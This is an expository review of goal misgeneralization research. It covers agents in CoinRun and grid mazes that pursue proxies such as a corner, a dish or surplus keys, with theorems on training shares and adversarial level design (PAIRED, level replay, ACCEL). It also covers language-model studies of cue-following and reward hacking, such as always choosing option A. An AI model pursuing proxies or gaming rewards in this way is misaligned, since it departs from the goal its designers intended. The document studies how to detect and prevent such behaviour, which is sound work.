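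The order of learning may also favour proxies. An agent cannot benefit from knowing when keys are useful until it can reach one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* therefore predicts that agents will become good at pursuing proxies first and learn the end later, if at all. By then, an agent that already earns nearly all the available reward has little to gain from learning the end. The argument is informal, and Langosco and colleagues did not separately test it or any of their own explanations.

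In all these cases the designers had built the correlation into the levels, but an agent can also create one through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later go to the goal of the same colour. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once it does this reliably, it can choose the goal from its position alone and forget the signal. When the researchers added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, it could no longer choose correctly.

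The link between position and colour appeared only after the agent had settled into a routine. The maze itself did not contain it, so a designer who inspected the levels beforehand would not have found it. *Breaking Habits* (2025) uses "habits" for such shortcuts, which work only along the routes an agent normally takes.

### A goal or only a reflex?

One objection is that the agent has no goal. It might just react to what is on the screen, while observers read a purpose into its movements. Langosco and colleagues respond with a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) that compares two ways of predicting a sequence of moves. The device explanation uses a rule that links each observation to an action. The agent explanation uses a goal, on the assumption that the system mostly takes the best moves towards it. The better explanation is the one that makes the observed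 moves more probable.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with four coloured balloons. When a triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device explanation as under the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by a factor of about 940. The comparison tests how well each explanation predicts behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive and can choose a move in Go without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. Langosco and colleagues likewise do not claim that their agents plan or search internally.

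The researchers applied the method to four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
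| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from losing ability, as the researchers intended. But they scripted these paths to imitate the behaviour they had seen, and did not run the calculation on the trained maze agents. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

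The device explanation was also a weak alternative, because its rules could use only the type of square directly ahead and the direction of the last move. A table listing the correct move for every square would reproduce the path to the old goal perfectly without containing any goal, but it would need up to 400 entries, and a new maze would require a new table. The trained agent found the corner in mazes it had never seen, which is better evidence against a simple reflex than the calculation is.

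Brown and Young placed each trained agent in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in training required such consistent preferences. But a reflex that responds more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others would also produce a consistent ranking, so the result is stronger evidence against erratic behaviour than against a reflex.

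The case for saying the agent has a goal is weakest in CoinRun. The rule "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" predicts nearly everything the agent did, including its passage through the wall, without assuming that it was trying to reach anything. In the maze, a rule would have to find a way to the corner from any starting point, so it is simpler to say that the agent is heading for the corner. The keys agent is more puzzling because it found its way to keys in changing places, as if it were pursuing them, but also chased the pictures of the keys it had already collected. It would have had no reason to chase the pictures if it wanted to possess keys, but it would if it was drawn to the sight of them.

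## How often must the means fail during training?

Suppose an agent in CoinRun has learned to run to the end of the level, and the designers place the coin, worth 10 reward, at random in 2% of the training levels. If the agent misses half of these coins, it loses an average of 5 reward in each of those levels. In general, if a share α of levels is distinguishing, as these are, and an agent following the proxy loses an average of C in each, an agent that pursues the end averages only αC more reward per level. In this example, the difference is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, so the agent that runs to the end of the level averages 9.9, while one that always gets the coin averages 10.

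A coin-seeker that falls into a pit in one level out of a hundred loses just as much as the runner, so designers who watch only the average score are unlikely to notice the runner. Even if the runner never dies, they would have to test it on about 400 levels from the same mixture before a shortfall of 0.1 reached twice the standard error. If it also dies in a tenth of the levels, they would need several thousand.

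However, the average understates how much the runner loses when it misses the coin, because it loses the whole reward in one level out of 100 and nothing in the rest. When it runs past a coin, its return can fall almost 10 short of the critic's estimate, and the algorithm makes the moves that led there much less likely. In ordinary levels the runner earns about what the critic predicts, so those levels change the policy little. Whether these rare but large corrections are enough depends on how often they recur before training ends and how much random variation the other levels add.

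### When a proxy is good enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal account of the problem. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for a reward that would make the proxy the right goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the end. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the most that any policy could earn:

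$$\exists\,\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta) \;\text{ such that }\; V^R(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

The words "at least one" make this a weak requirement. If walls cut the mouse off from the corner, no policy can reach it, so all policies are equally good at the proxy, including those that ignore the cheese. The maze therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse that heads for the corner may run into the cheese anyway. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because no policy can get any reward. The mouse could not reach the cheese in about 7% of the mazes that the researchers generated with randomly placed cheese, so the nominal share of distinguishing mazes slightly overstates the training signal.

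Their Theorem 1 covers training that comes close to the best possible average return but may not reach it. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a policy counts as near-optimal if its average return is at most ε below the best possible. If α ≤ ε, some near-optimal policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible return there, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment.

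The proof constructs this policy, which does what is best for the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than C. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, since whatever is best for the proxy there is also best for the end. It can lose at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns range from 0 to 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. If α and ε are both 0.02, C is 0.5 and every level after deployment is distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.02 in training and more than 0.5 afterwards.

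The condition is stricter than necessary for most proxies, because the proof allows for one that loses all the available reward. The CoinRun runner loses only half of it when the coin is placed randomly, so its average loss is 0.5α. With ε at 0.02, it would still count as near-optimal if 4% of the levels were distinguishing.

Theorem 1 shows that goal misgeneralization is possible under these conditions, but not that it is likely. A policy that pursues the end is also near-optimal, and the theorem does not determine which of the two a training algorithm will find. A share above ε is not necessarily safe either, because a proxy with a small C can remain near-optimal, and so can an agent that pursues the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels. Designers also cannot know ε before they train, so they cannot use the theorem to calculate a sufficient share.

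### Shares that worked

In CoinRun, the means had to fail in only a small share of training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place. When it was randomly placed in 2% of levels (2,000 of 100,000), the agent ran past the coin to the end far less often than when it never was, and larger shares helped further. The researchers did not test any share between zero and 2%, so the minimum could be lower.

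Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the lower part of the range with three tasks in a 13-by-13 grid, where each square has a one-in-four chance of being a wall. The mouse has at most 128 moves. They trained agents on mixes of ordinary and distinguishing levels, with the distinguishing share fixed at values from 0.001% to 10%, and also on each kind alone. Training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution is called domain randomization. They tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

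| Task | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese, with a dish in the maze | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they reached the corner, took the dish or carried surplus keys, so they had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the proxy.

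To see where the corner-maze agents failed, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Agents gradually found the cheese on more squares as they were trained with more distinguishing levels, but some still missed it on certain squares. An agent that does well on average can therefore still pursue the proxy in particular situations.

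### Why the corner needed ten times as much as the dish

The designers directly tested only one possible explanation for these differences. The agent sees the maze as a set of separate grids. One grid marked the cheese, but six identical grids marked the dish, to encourage the agent to follow it. When only one grid marked the dish, agents trained by domain randomization were fairly resistant to following it, even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding more copies of the grid made these agents markedly more likely to go for the dish.

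The redundant grids probably matter because each has its own connections into the network. Training adjusts all six sets of connections at once, so the dish's position influences the agent's moves sooner than the cheese's does. By the time the agent meets a level that distinguishes the two, it is already good at finding the dish. The same problem is likely in more realistic tasks wherever several cues accompany the end. In CoinRun, for example, the coin appears with a wall, a change of scenery and a long run to the right.

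Yet the dish task needed the smallest share of the three even with six copies, so other differences must have outweighed this one. Taking the dish ends the episode, so the mouse gets nothing if the cheese is elsewhere. In the keys task, an agent that hoards usually opens some chests anyway, and it loses little from the delay unless its detours use up the 128 moves. Suppose C is 4% of the available reward, which is roughly what an agent loses by opening every chest 40 moves late. Even if 10% of levels were distinguishing, an agent that pursues the end would then gain an average advantage of only 0.4% of the available reward.

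A small C cannot explain the corner maze, where a mouse that waits in the corner usually gets nothing. The mouse probably has more to learn in that maze. In ordinary dish levels, the target is on a different square each time, so the mouse practises finding its way to any part of the maze, and in the rare levels it only has to follow a different grid. In ordinary corner levels, it practises routes to a single square, so it has to learn from the rare levels both to look at the cheese and to reach places it has never had to go. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this explanation or the one based on a small C.

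A similar difference may explain why the means had to fail in only a modest share of CoinRun's training levels. The runner crosses the whole level anyway, so coins tend to appear near its path. It only has to turn aside when it sees one, whereas the mouse has to choose a different route starting with its first move.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

A 1% share gives the agent more distinguishing levels in a long training run than in a short one. In each round of training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated 256 new levels and let the agent make 128 moves in each, so 200 million moves covered about 1.6 million levels. In the dish task, the agent therefore got about 16,000 distinguishing levels at a 1% share, which was enough, and about 1,600 at a 0.1% share, which was too few.

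The researchers then extended training to 1,500 million moves. With the 0.1% share, the agent gradually stopped going for the dish, having seen up to 12,000 distinguishing levels by the end. Smaller shares were still inadequate, which the researchers describe as diminishing returns from longer training. But at 0.01%, the longer run included only about 1,200 distinguishing levels, fewer than the number that had already been too few at 0.1%. These results are consistent with the number of distinguishing levels mattering more than their share. However, they come from only three runs per setting, and the required number is not the same in every environment, since a 10% share in the corner maze came to about 160,000 levels.

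If the number of times the means fails is what matters, designers can make up for rare failures by training longer. Going from 200 million to 1,500 million moves takes 7.5 times as much training, nearly all of it on ordinary levels, where the agent learns nothing about the difference between means and end. Choosing levels where the agent does badly, instead of drawing them at random, would reduce the training on these ordinary levels.

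The grid maze results may not apply to training repeatedly on the same few levels, because every distinguishing level in those mazes was new. If designers have only twenty such levels and repeat them, the agent could memorize them and do badly on new ones, as agents trained on too few ordinary CoinRun levels did.

### Many small departures or a few large ones

Designers can move the coin a short way in many levels instead of a long way in a few. Shah and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. They chose the coin's horizontal position uniformly at random from a range that ended at the right-hand edge of the level, then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. An agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level still learned to collect coins anywhere.

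Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in their maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, with much less encouraging results. As they enlarged the region, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the exact corner was already an unreliable guide.

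Counting distinguishing levels would not have predicted the difference, because in most levels of both experiments the reward was slightly away from its usual place. The experiments differed in which strategies still earned nearly the full reward. A mouse that goes to the corner region first and then looks for the cheese makes at most a few extra moves, and at a discount factor of 0.999, four extra moves lower the return by 0.4%. Placing the cheese slightly away from the corner effectively ruled out the exact corner as a goal, but heading for the area around the corner still worked in every training maze.

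The corresponding substitute in CoinRun is to run to the last fifth of the level and look for the coin there. But the agent has to cross the rest of the level first, and if it has learned to go for any coin it sees, it will also collect coins on the way. The mouse's route to the corner may never pass the cheese. This difference is the most likely reason for the contrast, although Shah and colleagues also used a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and a pool of nearly 100 million levels.

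A wide range of cheese positions does not make up for too few distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the cheese in these levels to a square region at the corner, and varied the region from very small to the entire maze. Domain randomization did badly at every size. It had succeeded with cheese anywhere in the maze once the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10%, so the share in this experiment was presumably too low.

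The amount of variation can also depend on how long each episode lasts. In Shah and colleagues' game with monsters and shields, 25-step episodes were too short to teach agents when shields are useless, but agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200 steps, the length of the test. No agent was trained on 30 or 50 steps, so episodes shorter than 100 steps may also be enough.

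### Levels without rewards

In all these experiments, the agent received the correct reward in distinguishing levels. Designers may instead have situations where the coin and the wall are far apart, but no reliable way to score the agent's behavior there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method for this case, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), in *CoinRun*.

The researchers first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training and produced two candidate reward functions. Both fitted the original levels, but one gave reward for reaching the right-hand end and the other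 for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the function that rewarded getting the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, with that function as its reward.

Unrewarded levels can show that two goals call for different actions, but the person has to say which one the designers want. With two candidate goals this takes one yes-or-no answer, and with eight it would take three, provided the right goal is among them. Rewarded levels show both that the goals differ and which one is wanted, so they need no list of candidates.

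In tests on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins, an agent that moved and jumped rightwards at random got the coin 55.5% of the time. The ordinary trained agent got it 59.1% of the time, and the agent trained with the chosen reward got it 71.7% of the time. A "prudent" agent, which pursued the average of the two candidate rewards without a human's answer about which to use, reached 65.4%. This compromise is reasonable in CoinRun because the agent can go right and still get the coin, but it would be less attractive if each goal ruled out the other.

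Armstrong and colleagues report a more than fourfold improvement, based on how far each agent exceeded a random agent (16.2 percentage points against 3.6). The share of coins collected rose from 59% to 72%, so the agent still missed more than a quarter of them. The researchers did not report how an agent trained with true rewards for randomly placed coins would have done on the same test, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from a wrong goal and how much from the difficulty of the levels. Their scores are also not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

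Armstrong and one of his co-authors had a commercial interest in ACE, which is proprietary, because they worked for Aligned AI Limited, the company behind it. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it finds the two candidates, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment from the description.

### Cues in language models

Researchers can study the same problem in language models, where they can control the cue exactly. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with "(Reward: 5)" beside one option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. They always trained the models towards the correct answer, but varied how often the high number marked it. An example in which the number marks a wrong option serves the same purpose as a distinguishing level, because following the cue gives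 the wrong answer.

When researchers moved the cue, a high number, to a wrong option on a set of science questions, a model trained with a perfectly reliable cue chose that option 94.6% of the time. A model trained with a cue that was right only half the time did so in 5.3% of cases. As reliability increased between these two levels, cue-following rose sharply, though at different points for different models. When 5% of the training examples contradicted the cue, a Gemma model followed it less than Qwen and Llama models did. With a perfectly reliable cue, the models learned to follow the nonsense word "Florp" as readily as "Reward", so the effect did not depend on the word "Reward".

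The αC calculation needs a correction here, because it assumes that an agent pursuing the end always succeeds. The model trained with the half-reliable cue answered 91% of the science questions correctly when the cue was absent. Suppose that is also about how well a model does in training by working out the answers. A cue that is right 95% of the time then beats honest work, and following it becomes the worse policy only when more than 9% of the examples contradict it. In general, if an agent achieves the end with probability $a$ when it tries, and the proxy works in all ordinary cases and in no distinguishing ones, the proxy earns less only if

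$$\alpha > 1 - a.$$

The best policy would combine the cue with knowledge of the subject, so training may still favour some use of the cue beyond this point. But the inequality shows why the cue may need to fail more often in harder tasks. An agent that reaches the coin in 70% of attempts would do better by following a proxy that works in 80% of levels.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning with no distinguishing examples. They rewarded models for correct answers to 1,266 mathematics questions, with the correct answer always listed as option A, and then tested them with the options shuffled. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained with shuffled options got about 67% right.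 Larger Qwen models kept their accuracy and seldom defaulted to A, even though nothing in their training penalized it.

The inequality suggests a partial explanation. Always choosing A raised the small model's score from about 67% to 100%, but a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has little to gain from it. Ability was not the only factor, though. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 82% after training with shuffled options, but 31% after training with the answer always at A. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's size does not determine how susceptible it is.

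Adding shuffled examples late in training may also work less consistently than mixing them in from the start. When the researchers trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled options, some recovered almost completely, but others kept choosing A too often. Jia and Wu also ask whether the number of examples matters more in language models than their share of the training data, as some work on deliberately poisoned data suggests, but their experiments cannot separate the two effects.

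### Too many failures

Raising the share of training cases in which the means fails can make a model worse at cases where it works. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models that answer questions about images, varying the proportion of training images in which a familiar cue is misleading. As the proportion rose from zero to 100%, both models improved on new images with misleading cues and got worse on ordinary ones. Some of their accuracy on ordinary images had probably come from the cues, which are usually helpful.

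The grid mazes show when to expect this drop in performance. Agents trained only on distinguishing levels still did well in ordinary corner and dish mazes, where neither the corner nor the dish was ever useful in itself. In the keys task, agents trained only with ten keys and three chests had never been in a maze where picking up every key was useful, and they did worse when keys were scarce.

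## Can an adversary find the situations in which the means fails?

If only one training maze in a hundred has the cheese away from the corner, the mouse spends nearly all its training in mazes where heading for the corner leads to the cheese. A second program, called the adversary or teacher, could search for the mazes in which the mouse loses reward and train it mainly on those. The adversary only has to measure how much reward the mouse fails to collect, so it needs no information about corners. Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design.

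### Regret and low reward

The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the highest return any policy could expect there and the return $\pi$ can expect:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

For a distribution of levels $\Lambda$, the regret $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average over the levels in it. The adversary picks the distribution with the highest regret for the current policy, and training looks for the policy whose highest regret is lowest:

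$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This objective is called minimax regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for decisions where nobody can assign probabilities. In the paper's account, domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's older rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely.

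A simpler adversary would look for levels where the agent earns the least. The table compares the two adversaries on three mazes, with a discount factor of 0.999 and a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there.

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 moves away | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 20 moves away, off the mouse's route | 0.981 | 0 | 0.981 |
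| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximises regret picks the second maze. One that minimises return may pick the second or the third, because the mouse earns nothing in either. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese in the second maze, only the third still gives a return of zero, so the adversary settles on unsolvable mazes. Every policy scores zero there, so training has nothing to reinforce.

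In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner task, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the stored training mazes for most settings with a return-minimising adversary, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Dennis and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a simulated hopping robot whose adversary could push on its joints. Once the return-minimising adversary was allowed its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

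### Three adversaries

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which designers rarely know. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a protagonist (the agent the designers want), an antagonist and an adversary that builds levels. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary places the starting square, the goal and then obstacles, one at a time.
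2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at the level.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. It trains the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

In an unsolvable level, both agents earn nothing, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Levels therefore become harder as the protagonist improves. In tests on hand-designed mazes, PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and another difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained on random levels solved neither, and agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return solved the labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved the other maze.

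PAIRED may be worse at exposing a proxy goal that both agents share. If the protagonist and the antagonist have both learned to head for the corner, moving the cheese lowers their returns equally, so the measured difference between them is zero. The adversary would be rewarded for moving the cheese only if the antagonist found it by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test PAIRED, so how often this happens is unknown.

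Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, dispense with the learned level builder. Their algorithm, robust prioritized level replay, generates levels at random and stores the most useful ones in a buffer. At each step it does one of two things:

1. It generates new levels, lets the agent play them and estimates the agent's regret, but does not train the agent on them.
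2. It draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates.

After either step, the buffer keeps the levels with the highest estimates. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of drawing each stored level as

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C,$$

where $P_S$ favours levels with high estimated regret and $P_C$ favours levels the agent has not played for a long time. The second term is there because an estimate goes out of date as the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1 and stored 4,096 levels.

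Jiang and colleagues give a reason for having the agent play new levels without learning from them. They consider an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary could do better by changing only its own strategy. If a fraction $p$ of training uses high-regret levels and the rest uses random ones, the agent's worst-case regret is within $2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$ of the lowest possible, where $B^-$ and $B^+$ are the lowest and highest returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound falls to zero when all training uses high-regret levels.

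Random generation may almost never produce a useful level when many features have to occur together. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds editing to level replay. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL copies the level, changes a few details such as walls or the goal's position, and measures the agent's regret on the edited copy. If the regret is high, the copy joins the buffer. The method assumes that a small change to a level usually changes regret only slightly. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built increasingly complex mazes, and its agents solved nearly every test maze, while agents trained with level replay solved fewer than 80%.

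### One round in the mouse's maze

If a mouse heads for the corner and a generator puts the cheese elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a batch of 256 new mazes will contain, on average, two or three with the cheese outside the corner. In the others, the mouse's regret is close to zero.

In one of the unusual mazes, the cheese is 20 moves away and off the mouse's route. When regret is calculated exactly, this maze scores 0.981 and goes into the buffer ahead of all the ordinary ones. When the algorithm draws it for training, waiting in the corner earns nothing, and any attempt that reaches the cheese earns nearly 1. ACCEL then moves some walls or the starting square to make another maze with the cheese out of place.

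At this rate, random generation would need about 1,600 batches to fill all 4,096 places in the buffer with unusual mazes. Edited copies can fill it much sooner. As the mouse learns to fetch the cheese from one part of the maze, its regret there falls, and the buffer shifts towards positions where it still fails to reach the cheese. If the mouse later starts ignoring the cheese again, regret rises and such mazes become a priority again.

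### Why low regret carries over to deployment

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers training that comes close to minimax regret without quite reaching it. Suppose the worst-case regret of a policy $\pi$ is at most ε above the lowest that any policy can achieve:

$$\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon.$$

Then on any deployment distribution over the same levels, the average return of $\pi$ is within ε of the best possible.

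The proof is short. The agent can observe which level it is in, so a single policy $\pi^*$ could play every level optimally. That policy has no regret anywhere, which makes the lowest achievable worst-case regret zero. The regret of $\pi$ is therefore at most ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution $\Lambda_D$. Since $\pi^*$ also earns the highest possible average return on $\Lambda_D$,

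$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_D) = V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda_D) - G^R(\pi;\Lambda_D) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_D) - \varepsilon.$$

This result does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. Under ordinary training, a policy can fall far short of optimal in 2% of levels and still have a nearly optimal average, but an adversary can put all the weight on that 2%. With ε at 0.02, a mouse that falls 0.981 short of optimal in even one maze fails the condition. A policy that pursues a proxy can still pass if it falls less than 0.02 short in every level.

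Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must satisfy the minimax condition. Designers who want protection against all shifts among the given levels therefore need a policy that meets this condition, although some other training method might happen to find one.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. If the designers let the adversary move walls but not the cheese, it can't expose a preference for the corner, and the theorem doesn't cover mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Likewise, if the designers of an AI scheduler never thought to simulate a pandemic, the guarantee doesn't cover how the scheduler would behave in one.

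Regret in the theorem is also defined by the training reward, even if that reward is wrong. If a bug in CoinRun rewards touching the wall, the adversary will select the levels where an agent fetches a displaced coin instead. Searching for high-regret levels could even give such errors more influence than random sampling would, because a level where a bug gives an enormous reward also has enormous regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

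A weak adversary loosens the bound. If the regret on the levels it picks is always within η of the highest possible, the guarantee becomes ε + η. An adversary that never finds a maze with displaced cheese falls short of the highest regret by almost the whole range of returns, which makes the guarantee useless. The theorem does not ensure that a practical algorithm will find high-regret levels, or that training on them will converge.

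Partial observation causes a subtler problem. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse has time to try only one side. Its best worst-case strategy is to choose at random, for a regret of about 0.5, and the adversary can keep presenting these two mazes forever. A mouse that also loses about 0.5 in fully visible mazes, by going to the corner half the time, is no worse by the minimax standard, so training gives it no incentive to improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this unavoidable regret to their bound and point to a refinement by Beukman and colleagues that keeps reducing regret in the remaining levels.

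### The experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with level replay and ACCEL in their three grid tasks, where the agent could observe the whole maze. They calculated regret in two ways for each adversary. The exact version computed the best possible return for every maze. The estimated version used the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze, minus its current average.

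In the corner task, every adversarial method produced agents that fetched the cheese when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some still worked at smaller shares. Domain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The other versions each failed below some threshold, because an adversary that rarely finds a distinguishing level has little to store or copy.

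The result depended on what ACCEL could edit. In the main experiments, it made twelve random changes to each level but never moved the cheese relative to its usual place or switched the numbers of keys and chests, so it could make variants of the distinguishing levels it found but could not create one from an ordinary level. In another version, the last change put the cheese in a random place, and the adversary then filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none. Somebody still had to make the cheese's position editable, but they did not need to suspect that the mouse was relying on it.

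A third version reset the cheese after each round of edits, using the same odds as the generator. At a share of 1%, that puts the cheese back in the corner in 99 of 100 edited copies. This version did worse than the one that left the cheese where it was, so much of ACCEL's advantage seems to come from keeping rare levels once it finds them.

Adding extra copies of the grid that marks the dish made domain randomization worse but hardly changed how often the adversaries selected distinguishing levels. Regret depends on how much reward the agent loses, whichever feature attracted it, so a stronger cue doesn't make the loss harder to detect.

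The adversarial methods roughly doubled training time. A run in the corner or dish task took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40, because the algorithm also had to play levels it did not train on. In the dish task, at shares below 0.1%, agents trained on random levels (domain randomization) were less reliable even after 1,500 million moves than agents trained with most adversarial methods were after 200 million. But some adversarially trained agents still missed the cheese on particular squares.

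### When a consistent habit hides the regret

In the keys task, domain randomization did better than ACCEL with estimated regret. The estimate compares the agent's performance with its own best, so it is accurate only if the agent has done well in the level before.

Invented figures show how this can mislead the adversary. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, an agent that hoards keys opens one chest per attempt, for a return of about 1. The best possible return is 2.9, so its true regret is 1.9. But the agent has never earned more than 1 there, so its estimated regret is zero. In an ordinary maze with three keys and ten chests, the same agent averages 2.5 but once earned 2.9 by luck, so its estimated regret is 0.4. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary maze and discards the one in which the hoarding would have been exposed.

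Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain their result in the same way. Chests are scarce in distinguishing mazes, so the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. The problem was worse for ACCEL than for level replay, probably because ACCEL's edits produced more copies of the mazes that scored highly on the faulty estimate. The problem disappeared when regret was calculated exactly, which was possible only because the mazes were small. For each maze, the program compared 21,600 orders in which the agent might collect keys and open chests.

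The weakness is a particular problem for breaking habits. The more consistently an agent follows a proxy, the less often it finds the better course of action, and the smaller its estimated regret becomes. The adversary can more easily find situations where the proxy fails if the agent still varies its behaviour.

Another common estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which an attempt goes better than the critic predicted. If the critic predicts cheese in the corner and the mouse finds none, the result is worse than predicted and adds nothing to the score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor.

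Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose using the disappointments instead. If the critic's values are correct and the level involves no chance, then

$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_{t}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big] - V(s_0).$$

The first term is the agent's highest expected return at any point in the attempt, and the second is its expected return at the start. Suppose an agent's expected return is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.9 when it wanders onto a particular square, but the agent then turns away. Ignoring discounting, a return of 0.9 was evidently achievable, so the regret is at least 0.6. The full method averages a related quantity over the whole attempt to limit the effect of errors in the critic.

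Mead and colleagues tested this in mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to open a door. It can walk around the door in most random mazes, so few of them help it learn what the key is for. Level replay did extremely poorly with both older estimates and much better with the new one. The researchers also trained a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it, so that the generator gets credit for the particular walls and doors that caused trouble. The generator did best, by a wider margin in larger mazes, though training took about four times as long.

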